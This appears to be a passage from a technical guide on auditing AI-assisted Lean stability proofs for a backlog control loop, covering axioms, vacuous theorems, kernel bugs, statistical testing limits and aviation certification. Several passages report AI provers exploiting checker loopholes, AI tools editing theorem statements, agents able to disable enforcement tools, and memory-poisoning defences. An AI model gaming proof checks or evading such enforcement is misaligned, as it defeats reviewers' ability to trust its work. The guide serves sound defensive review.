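Suppose a supplier sends the backlog team a repository and claims that its controller is "proved stable in Lean with no sorry". The claim can be true and still mean very little, because Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. A reviewer has to find out what that statement is, what it assumes, and whether it describes the team's loop.

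### What "no sorry" shows

`sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of anything. Authors use it to postpone a step while they work on the rest. Lean compiles the file, prints a warning and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof). With `sorry` as its proof, `backlog_bound` would compile even if its limit were changed from 10 to 1.

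If a theorem doesn't depend on `sorryAx`, nobody has left a step open in this way. Searching the files for "sorry" doesn't establish this, because the gap may be in an imported library, and Lean also turns some failed proofs into the same axiom. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes the automated translation of a theorem from quantum complexity theory into Lean. It records such a case from April 2026, in which a proof was missing and `sorryAx` had spread through the dependencies.

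The absence of a warning doesn't show that a proof is valid either. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a tactic called `apply?` report success with no warning, although no finished theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. At least three claimed proofs from the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 contained this fault.

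### Rebuilding the proof

The audit starts with a fresh build on the reviewer's machine. Lean and mathlib change every month, so the repository must fix the exact versions of both. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also recommends checking that the build includes the main theorem. `lake build` normally compiles only the files that the project's root file imports, directly or indirectly. If the file containing `backlog_bound` isn't among them, the build can succeed even if that file has errors.

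The reviewer should build the proof in a sandbox, because Lean tactics are programs and can do anything on the machine that runs them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This makes sense even if the AI has no bad intent, because if training rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts, it also rewards the model for finding loopholes.

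### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms backlog_bound` lists every axiom that the theorem and its lemmas depend on. For a theorem about real numbers, this is a good result:

```
'backlog_bound' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty. With the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.
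- `Quot.sound`: if a construction treats related objects as the same, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, they become equal.

Ordinary mathematics accepts all three, and mathlib's real numbers depend on them. Any other name on the list needs an explanation. For example, the supplier could have written:

```
axiom settles (x : ℕ → ℝ) (k : ℕ) :
  |x k| ≤ 10 + 0.7^k * (|x 0| - 10)
```

With `settles` assumed as an axiom, the proof of `backlog_bound` is one word long and contains no `sorry`. But the axiom is false, because it covers every sequence of numbers, including one that jumps from 0 to 1,000, and someone could use it to prove in Lean that 0 = 1. Readers can catch this trick by checking the axiom list, which includes `settles`.

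An axiom name containing `_native` means that Lean ran compiled code and accepted the answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits exploited faults outside the kernel to produce a very short bogus proof of the theorem. The proof compiled, but one `_native` axiom appeared alongside the three standard ones.

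An extra axiom can be legitimate. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) allows for an axiom that stands for an important earlier result too hard to formalise, but adds that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The missing existence theorem for differential equations might qualify as such a result.

### Four classes of assumption

Koomullil sorts the axioms behind proofs about language model pipelines into four classes:

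| Class | Example | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard axioms | `propext` | nothing |
| Mathematical placeholders | Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of random samples strays | a proof in Lean |
| Cryptographic assumptions | nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | according to Koomullil, a formal description of the hash function |
| Judgments by models or people | a language model correctly decides whether a document supports a claim | nothing; it needs regular testing |

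The entry for cryptography seems too optimistic. A formal description would make the assumption precise but would not prove it. The wording also matters, because a hash function maps unlimited inputs to a limited number of outputs, so some inputs must share a hash. An axiom stating that no two inputs share a hash would therefore be contradictory for a fully defined function.

Koomullil audited 46 declarations (theorems and definitions). Of these, 17 depend on no axioms, and the other 29 depend only on the standard axioms and declared assumptions from the other classes. Five assumptions are judgments by models or people. For each, Koomullil asks for test evidence, the range of inputs the evidence covers, and a schedule for repeating the test. The judgment about documents, for instance, needs retesting every month and whenever the documents or the model change.

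Koomullil warns that "axiom-free" describes only how the proof works, though it sounds like the highest grade. The rules for file commands are in the axiom-free group, yet they let through six unsafe proposals. `backlog_bound` needs all three standard axioms only because it uses real numbers.

The four classes also don't cover assumptions about the plant. In `backlog_bound`, the limit of 3 on disturbances is a hypothesis, so it is part of the statement and doesn't appear in the axiom list. A supplier who changed `settles` from an axiom to a hypothesis would get a clean list. The project on quantum complexity checks for this automatically by comparing the words in a theorem's hypotheses with those in its conclusion. A reworded assumption could presumably evade this check, so someone still has to read the statement.

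### Reading the statement and its definitions

The command `#check @backlog_bound` prints the theorem with all its hypotheses, including any the author declared earlier in the file. Rute mentions placing inconsistent variables before a theorem as a simple way to make a worthless proof look convincing. The reviewer should compare the output with the statement the team agreed on, because some AI tools edit statements and definitions as well as proofs (*The Equational Theories Project*, 2025).

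Then come the definitions. Doll and Shames stress that Lean gives no guarantee about these and that a slight change can make a wrong statement provable. Suppose the supplier's main theorem is that `V` is a Lyapunov function for the loop, and another file contains

```
def V (x : ℝ) : ℝ := 0
```

In Doll and Shames's library, `IsLyapunov` means that V is continuous, never negative and never increasing along the loop. The zero function meets these conditions for every loop, even one with c fixed at 2.5, which diverges. But it fails the other two conditions of their stability theorem, because it is also zero away from the target and its sublevel sets are not compact. The reviewer should therefore check that the theorem's conclusion is stability, not just `IsLyapunov`.

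Lean's arithmetic also differs from ordinary arithmetic. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and any number divided by zero is 0. If the supplier stores the backlog b and the target r as natural numbers and defines the deviation as b − r, every backlog below the target has a deviation of zero, so the team could run out of work without violating the bound. Similarly, if a server scaler defines load as requests divided by machines, the load is zero when every machine is off, however many requests arrive.

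Such faults are common even when nobody is trying to deceive. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal statements from five benchmarks for AI provers and variants of those benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, found a definite fault, such as a counterexample or hypotheses that cannot all hold. The variants overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate.

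*AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library of statistical learning theory written with AI, reports three false statements that had passed several rounds of the AI's own review. One used rectangles to bound the area under a curve in a way that works only if the curve always rises or always falls. The agent couldn't prove these statements, so it kept leaving `sorry` in place and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking a statement when its `sorry` persists.

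### Can the hypotheses all hold?

A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose someone types 0.8 instead of 0.3 in the gate's rule:

```
theorem backlog_perfect (x u : ℕ → ℝ)
  (gate : ∀ k, ∃ c : ℝ, 0.8 ≤ c ∧ c ≤ 0.7 ∧ u k = -c * x k) :
  ∀ k, x k = 0
```

This theorem states that the backlog never deviates from its target. No number is both at least 0.8 and at most 0.7, so Lean accepts a proof, just as it would with the mistyped |w| ≤ −3. The proof contains no `sorry`, and its axiom list looks normal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a real case in an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench, where a condition meant to pick out the smallest period of a sequence could never be met.

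A program can search for such contradictions, but finding none doesn't prove that there are none. An example that meets every hypothesis does. For `backlog_bound`, take the loop with the weakest permitted correction and the largest disturbance:

x(k) = 10 + 90·0.7^k, u(k) = −0.3·x(k), w(k) = 3.

The reviewer can have Lean check that these sequences satisfy all three hypotheses. The sequences also reach the theorem's bound exactly at every step, so the bound cannot be lowered for a starting value of 100.

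The example shouldn't be too simple. If the gate's rule applied only when x(k) is nonzero, the contradictory version would still allow a backlog that stays at its target forever. An example with every value at zero would therefore pass despite the mistake, which starting at 100 would reveal.

### Trying the theorem on a real case

The next step is to apply the theorem to the gate that the team will run, by proving that the gate's program satisfies the hypothesis `gate`. For a gate that sends whole numbers of tasks, the proof fails at a deviation of 1, the special case noted earlier, so the supplier has to change the theorem as well as the program.

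A loop that is known to be bad makes a useful second test. Consider these two conclusions:

```
∃ B, ∀ k, |x k| ≤ B
∀ k, ∃ B, |x k| ≤ B
```

The upper line means that one bound B holds at every step. In the lower line, B may be different at each step, so the line is true of any sequence, including the diverging loop with c = 2.5, which violates the upper line. Although the two lines look alike, a theorem that proves only the lower one does not establish stability, even if it is called a "stability theorem".

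### Matching each claim with a theorem

Papers usually claim more than their authors have formalised. A reviewer can list the claims and ask for the name of the Lean theorem behind each one. For the backlog, the list might begin like this:

| Claim | What Lean has checked |
|---|---|
| From 100, the deviation is below 12.6 after ten steps | `backlog_bound` with k = 10 |
| The loop is input-to-state stable | only a bound for disturbances of up to 3 |
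| The limit is 16 if readings arrive two steps late | nothing; this is a calculation by hand |
| The gate's program follows the rule | nothing until someone proves it |

Readers can easily miss that `backlog_bound` does not prove ISS. ISS requires a limit that shrinks with the disturbance, but the theorem still gives a limit of 10 when there is no disturbance. A more general theorem would allow any bound D on the disturbance and replace 10 with D/0.3. The same list should mark any step that relies on a solver's answer without a Lean proof.

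*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a good model of disclosure. A table matches its results with Lean names and files, and an appendix separates what Lean has checked from what is proved only on paper. The system it describes protects an agent's long-term memory from poisoned content. Its two main theorems are that every value reaching a sensitive tool is something the user typed or approved for that tool, and that hidden untrusted content can influence the agent only through what the approval screen displays.

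Lean has checked the core for a single user. Only paper proofs support the protocol for sharing memory between users, all the probability bounds, and the results about how much approval work users face. The distinction matters because the abstract uses "prove" for both.

Jiang and colleagues also list ten differences between the Lean model and the system in the paper. For example, if a tool call aborts halfway, the paper's rules keep the approvals given so far, but the Lean model does not. They report three corrections they made to the specification while formalising it. One requires the system to copy approved values under a new identifier, because relabelling the original would expose an identifier that depends on the attacker. However, the Lean files are available only on request until publication, so a reader of the preprint can't rebuild them straight away.

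OpenAI took a similar approach when it released ten mathematical results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one file lists twelve main theorems with their Lean names, locations and axioms. A reviewer can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which makes clear that no human peer review had taken place.

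### Checking with other kernels

The kernel is software and can have bugs. People found several in the summer of 2026, mostly with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found using GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any statement accepted.

Three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the report, and nanoda's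 bug had been fixed a week earlier. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that this is going to keep happening.

In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to get a false proof accepted, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The checker nanoda rejected the exploits of one bug but accepted a false proof based on another. The developers believe that a different checker, lean4lean, does not have the bug that led nanoda to accept that proof. However, lean4lean did have the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof", because it had copied that part of the kernel's design. Developers are also trying to prove the checkers correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work uncovered an earlier bug.

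Checking a proof with a second kernel is therefore worthwhile, and using several is better, but all of them need to be up to date. Pinning versions makes a build reproducible but also preserves old bugs. Jiang and colleagues pin Lean 4.31.0, which is older than all the fixes described here. A reviewer can rebuild with the pinned version and then run current checkers on the exported proof.

A tool called comparator combines several steps of the audit. The reviewer writes a file with the expected statement of `backlog_bound` and `sorry` as its proof, and the supplier submits the real proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and checks that the statements match, including every definition they use, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. With the `--paranoid` option, it checks the proof with several independently written kernels. The reviewer can then rely on their own team's statement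 instead of the supplier's.

All these kernel bugs required a deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from strangers or from unreviewed AI, but a misstated theorem is the more likely problem in a proof written in good faith.

### What still needs someone who knows the plant

Programs can rebuild a proof, list its axioms, recheck it with other kernels and compare its statement with a reference version. They can also flag suspicious arithmetic and some contradictory hypotheses. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested such checks by planting errors in formal models of games and in proofs about them. The Lean-based procedure caught all 12 invalid proof certificates, and a separate audit flagged all six vacuous theorems. But the Lean-based procedure missed the errors planted in the rules of the games, as well as theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model. The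 proofs in those cases were valid, and finding the errors required knowledge of the game.

The backlog has no rulebook to compare against. Suppose the supplier measured disturbances of up to 3 tasks per hour, but the gate acts only once per eight-hour shift. The disturbance per step can then reach 24, and the limit is 80 instead of 10. The proof would still pass every automatic check, because w in Lean is a real number with no unit. A Lean expert reading the statement would find nothing wrong either, but someone who works with the backlog would probably ask how long a step is.

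## What testing has to establish

The theorem `backlog_bound` assumes that disturbances stay within 3, that readings are fresh and that the gate applies its rule. A proof about the equations can't confirm these assumptions, so the team has to test them. It can test each one separately, sometimes without the AI, whereas without a proof it would have to run the whole loop and hope to hit the combinations of AI choices and disturbances that matter. In either case, a single bad run is enough to refute a claim, but it is harder to know what to conclude when nothing goes wrong.

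### What a clean record shows

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

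| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 282 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

In *Stable Agentic Control*, all 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 ended with the same payoff for the attacker. That result is consistent with up to one run in 14 ending differently. The claims also held on all 282 attack graphs, but they could still fail on up to about 1.1% of similar graphs.

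If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). A test of t hours without failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that λ is at most about 3/t. Showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes about three billion hours without failure, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

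### Independent trials and representative conditions

The formula requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. The 282 graphs came from 161 organisations, according to Horizon3. If graphs from the same organisation tend to behave alike, the effective number of trials is closer to 161 and the bound is closer to 1.8%. The 40 runs covered four temperature settings. If there were ten runs at each, the bound for any one setting rises to 26%.

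A failure rate also depends on the system's environment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that nobody knew how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A backlog test run during a quiet month is weak evidence of how the system will behave at the end of the financial year.

Neither assumption holds when there is an attacker. A million random tests would have a 93% chance of missing the 32-bit gate's overflow fault, but an attacker who knows about the fault can trigger it at every step.

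Updating the AI model also invalidates them, because the failure-free record belongs to the old model. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that a bad bug fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. The proof and the tests of the gate remain valid because they don't depend on the model. But the disturbances may need to be measured again. If the new model closes tasks carelessly and customers reopen them, the reopened tasks count as arrivals and w grows.

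### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates required of systems such as aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails once in ten billion hours on average. Merely waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, after t₀ hours without failure,

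P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is 1/2, so a system that has run for a year without a failure has only an even chance of running another year without one.

Fixing bugs as they appear isn't enough, because the bugs that cause the most frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point.

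Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. But they may share a weakness and fail together once in ten million hours, in which case a century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A team that uses one language model to check another should expect a similar problem.

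Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If the backlog's gate acts once per eight-hour shift, one failure per billion hours equals eight per billion decisions. Ruling out a higher rate takes 375 million decisions without a failure. A test program that runs the gate 1,000 times per second would finish them in just over four days. If each decision also required ten seconds of the AI's time, the test would take 119 years on one machine. Even when a fast test is possible, its simulated inputs may not be representative.

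### Adding a proof to the evidence

Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if it is strong. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a median time to failure of a million hours but can be tested for only 1,000. In the simplest version of their formula, the test adds 1,000 hours to the observer's earlier estimate of the median, so the observer would have to believe before testing that the median was 999,000 hours.

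In 1993, they did not think proofs could justify such a belief, mainly because a proof is about a formal description and not the real product. They expected that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problems.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) keeps the main conclusion of their earlier article but changes the emphasis. Faster computers allow much more simulated testing, so doubts about the test setup matter more, such as whether the software that checks the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also treat a proof as evidence that a system is perfect, meaning that its software never causes it to fail, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

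This makes a proof and a test easier to combine. Suppose the backlog team is 90% sure that all the theorem's assumptions hold, in which case trials never fail. Otherwise, each trial fails with an unknown probability p. After n clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is

0.1·p·(1 − p)^n / (0.9 + 0.1·(1 − p)^n).

For n = 282, the worst value of p is close to 1/282, and the result is about one in 7,000. With no prior knowledge and no proof, it is one in 284. The difference is greater over a long period. With the proof, the chance that the loop never fails is at least 90%, however long it runs. A clean test record alone can't support any such claim.

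The result depends heavily on the 90%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to draw conservative conclusions from an expert's uncertain claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the cautious estimate is about one failure in 100 uses, almost all of it due to the 1% doubt rather than the claimed rate.

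In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. The obvious way to quantify the reliability of proofs would be to record how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was doing this. Bug studies are the closest substitute for such a record.

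### Where verified software has failed

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote a program that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert.

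Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the C code. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor allowed a number too large for an instruction's 16-bit field. The team found no errors in the verified optimisation stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. After about six years of processor time, they could not make the version then under development produce wrong code.

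Later experience with CompCert is similar. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the known problems were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that one nuclear control platform uses CompCert but avoids the extensions that the compiler's proof doesn't cover.

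Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They reviewed the code and specifications, and used a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and produced disk errors. They found 16 bugs in total:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. One server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because the code assumed that requests always arrived whole.
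- Two were in specifications. In one case, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against executing a request twice, and the program still passed verification.
- Three were in the verification tools. One tool reported success for every program, even a false one, whenever the solver behind it crashed.

A search lasting more than eight months found no errors in the verified protocols themselves. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four widely used unverified systems within a year. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users.

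Newer studies also find faults in the specifications and proofs themselves. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in verified specification and proof code. Bhargavan had written for libcrux's developers in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code (*The strengths and limits of formal verification*). Bhargavan also reports that an older library, HACL*, had two specification errors in nine years, while bugs in its unverified connecting code were more common.

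AI agents can now do much of this testing. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude agent that ran 105 million tests on a compression program verified in Lean. Its operator had first removed the theorems so that Claude would not know about the proofs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found a crash in the program's unverified code for reading archive files.

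| Study | Specification, model or proof | Verification tools | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert only | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Kobeissi | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| kirancodes.me | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These are counts of bugs found, not failure rates, and they depend on where people looked. They can't justify a figure like the 90% above, but they suggest where to test first. In a control loop, the shim layer is the code that reads sensors and sends commands, and the plant model is part of the specification.

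Verification tools need testing too. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. One solver, Z3, wrongly reported some problems as unsatisfiable. Philipp also planted defects to attack a verification system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules for the agents had six leaks.

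Two AI auditors can find more specification errors than one. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark built from verified software, describes an audit that found 38 cases of faulty specifications. Some contradicted each other, and others lacked a necessary condition. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 cases and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would imply a total of about 40, about two more than they found. But they probably miss some of the same errors, which would make the true total higher.

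### A test plan for the backlog

The team can start by measuring w, logging x(k+1) − x(k) − u(k) at each step and regularly checking the readings against a hand count. Suppose 1,000 steps, about 11 months of eight-hour shifts, contain no value above 3. At 95% confidence, the true rate of values above 3 could still be as high as 0.3% per step, or about three a year. If the team chose 3 because it was the largest value in the log, the next 1,000 steps have a roughly even chance of containing a larger one, since the largest of 2,000 similar values is equally likely to fall in either half.

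Proving the theorem for a larger bound, such as 5, is therefore safer and gives a limit of 16.7. The team should also work out the effect of a violation. A single disturbance of 9 can push a deviation of 10 up to 16, but the excess over 10 then shrinks by at least 30% per step and is down to about 1 after five steps.

To measure the reading delay, the team can add ten marked dummy tasks at a known time and see when the reading changes. It should repeat this at the busiest times and use the longest delay, not the average, since the proof has to cover the worst case.

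The team next introduces deliberate faults in and around the gate. It can kill the gate halfway through a step, fill the gate's disk, send it an incomplete reading, or deliver a correction more than once, as a network might. If c is 0.7 and the team's system executes a correction twice, a deviation of 100 becomes −40. The bound on the deviation still holds, though the team may run out of work. If the system executes every correction three times, each step multiplies the deviation by −1.1 and the loop diverges. Numbering the corrections lets the system ignore repeats. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of crashes cause harm, the team needs 59 crashes without harm, under conditions like those in service.

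The failure rate on random proposals is irrelevant to attacks, so testers should know the gate's code and aim at its weak points, such as arithmetic that overflows on large numbers. They should also look for ways around the gate. Philipp's enforcement tools ran under the same operating-system account as the agents they controlled, so an agent could have disabled them. The backlog's AI should have an account that can send proposals to the gate but can't change the gate or the backlog.

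The team can test the specification by breaking the gate's code and checking that its proof fails. *MutDafny* (2025) applies this method, called mutation testing, to specifications in the verification language Dafny, with 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. For example, changing the gate's upper limit from 0.7 to 0.8 should make the proof fail. But the proof still succeeds if the gate is changed to ignore the AI and always send −0.5·x, because the rule doesn't require the gate to pass on good proposals. A team that wants this requirement has to add it to the specification.

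Some assumptions can fail after the tests are over, so the team also needs checks in service and a planned response for each failure:

| Assumption | Check in service | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances stay within the bound | compare each reading with the prediction | after one violation, log it and continue; after several, recalculate the limit |
| Readings are fresh | compare timestamps with the clock | bypass the AI and send −0.1·x |
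| The gate follows its rule | have a separate program check the gate's log | cut off the AI and call a person |
| The system carries out corrections in full | count the tasks actually removed | reduce the corrections and recalculate the limit |
| The count is right | count tasks by hand every week | repair the sensor and check recent results |
| The AI model is unchanged | record its version | measure w again and repeat the tests of its work |

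The response to late readings is −0.1·x, which is weaker than the gate's usual fallback and so tolerates longer delays. By the same calculation as before, a constant factor of 0.1 remains stable with readings up to 15 steps old. But the weaker correction is less accurate, and a steady disturbance of 3 leaves the backlog 30 tasks from its target.

To get an overall figure, Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously counting every broken assumption as a failure. If the team tests three assumptions for 1,000 clean steps each, the three rates of 0.3% add up to 0.9% per step, with overall confidence of at least 85%. That is worse than the 0.3% that 1,000 clean steps of the whole loop would give. Splitting up the tests therefore helps only if the team can test some parts much faster than the whole loop, as with the gate, or can show that a broken assumption does little harm, as with a single large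 disturbance.

Before the loop goes into service, the team should also trigger every alarm and check that the planned response works. Otherwise, the first test of the −0.1·x fallback will come when readings are already late.

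## What certification authorities require

The backlog team may need approval for its theorem, gate, test records and plans for each way its assumptions can fail, depending on what the tasks are. An ordinary office backlog needs no certificate, but an aircraft control loop does, and aviation has the most explicit rules about what a proof can contribute to certification.

### Objectives instead of failure rates

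No affordable test can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, therefore sets no failure rate. It sets objectives for how developers specify, write and check the software. Safety engineers first assign the software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
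|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | hazardous | 69 | each decision, both ways |
| C | major | 62 | each statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no set amount of code |
| E | none | 0 | nothing |

Suppose the backlog's gate had to meet level A. The gate accepts a proposed correction if it has the opposite sign to the deviation and its size is at least 30% and at most 70% of the deviation's. At a deviation of 100, four proposals exercise these three conditions fully. A correction of −50 passes, and +50, −20 and −80 each break exactly one condition. The gate with the 32-bit overflow fault handles all four correctly.

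DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs, but the obvious test, using the largest signed 32-bit integer, would miss the fault too. Multiplying that integer by ten wraps around to −10, so the gate correctly rejects the proposal. An attempt to prove the code correct would fail at the multiplication.

Certification under DO-178C mainly checks that code meets its requirements. By the early 2010s, investigators had not attributed any fatal accident to code failing to meet its requirements since the previous version, DO-178B, appeared in 1992. But the requirements can be wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a control function called MCAS largely did what its requirements specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

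The two parts of a proof about a control loop therefore fall under different standards. `backlog_bound` shows that the gate's rule is good enough. This is a claim about requirements, which aviation handles at the level of the whole system under ARP4754, a companion standard to DO-178C. The proof that the gate's program obeys the rule falls under DO-178C itself.

### Which tests a proof can replace

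Certification credit means that an authority accepts evidence as meeting an objective. Under DO-178B, developers who wanted credit for a proof had to persuade the authority that their method deserved it. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), users complained that there were no objective criteria for judging projects that sought this credit. A project could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, so they had good reason to want an alternative to testing.

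Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who worked for an engine-control company, Airbus, NASA and the French research centre ONERA, describe how a committee set out to make formal methods a recognised route. The result was RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333. It places three conditions on a proof method:

- The notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and meaning.
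- The method must be sound. The definition, which AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes, is that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true".
- The developer must describe and justify every assumption.

Lean easily meets the first condition. The team would cite Lean's logic and kernel to meet the second. The third takes the most work because the team has to support each hypothesis of `backlog_bound` with evidence about the real backlog.

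DO-333 does not let a proof replace everything:

| Question about the gate | Can a proof answer it? |
|---|---|
| Are the requirements consistent? | yes, once they are formal, but people must confirm that they express what was meant |
| Does the source code meet them? | yes |
| Does the compiled program meet them? | yes, if the proof covers the binary or the developer shows that compilation preserved the property |
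| Did the checks cover enough? | yes, with other arguments in place of test coverage |
| Does the program work on the target computer? | no, this takes tests on that computer |

If proofs replace all the low-level tests, there is no test coverage to measure. The developer must instead show that the proofs cover each requirement completely and that the requirements define an output for every input. The developer must also rule out code that serves no purpose and unintended data flows. Mutation testing shows that the gate's rule allows the gate to ignore the AI, and requiring a defined output for every input would expose the same gap.

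Tests on the target computer remain mandatory because a proof about code establishes little about memory, interrupts or timing. For the backlog, these tests could also reveal that readings arrive two steps late.

### Who has earned credit for a proof

Airbus earned certification credit for formal proofs before DO-333 existed. Its engineers wrote logical formulas stating what must be true before and after each function in a C program runs. They then used Caveat, a prover from the French research agency CEA, to try to prove automatically that the code satisfied these formulas. For part of the A380's most critical software, these proofs replaced unit tests, which check one function at a time.

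In an earlier precedent from rail, Matra Transport used the B method to develop the safety software for the driverless Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998. The B method derives a program from its specification through proved steps. The developers discharged nearly 28,000 proof obligations and skipped unit tests of the proved code.

Both cases involve safety properties or the behaviour of single functions. Neither is a precedent for granting certification credit for a stability theorem, but DO-333's three conditions do not rule out such credit.

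Moy (2017), who works for the software company AdaCore, reported that no avionics project had acknowledged using DO-333 in its first five years, and blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. NASA had already tried to address this problem by commissioning Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write *DO-333 Case Studies*, a set of worked examples for applicants and authorities. The examples apply theorem proving and two methods that are more automatic to a flight guidance system. This system is part of a control loop because it compares an aircraft's state with the desired one and commands pitch and roll.

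Engineers more often support a control law with simulation. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* describes another supplement, DO-331, whose main contribution is guidance on earning certification credit for simulating models.

### Qualifying a proof assistant

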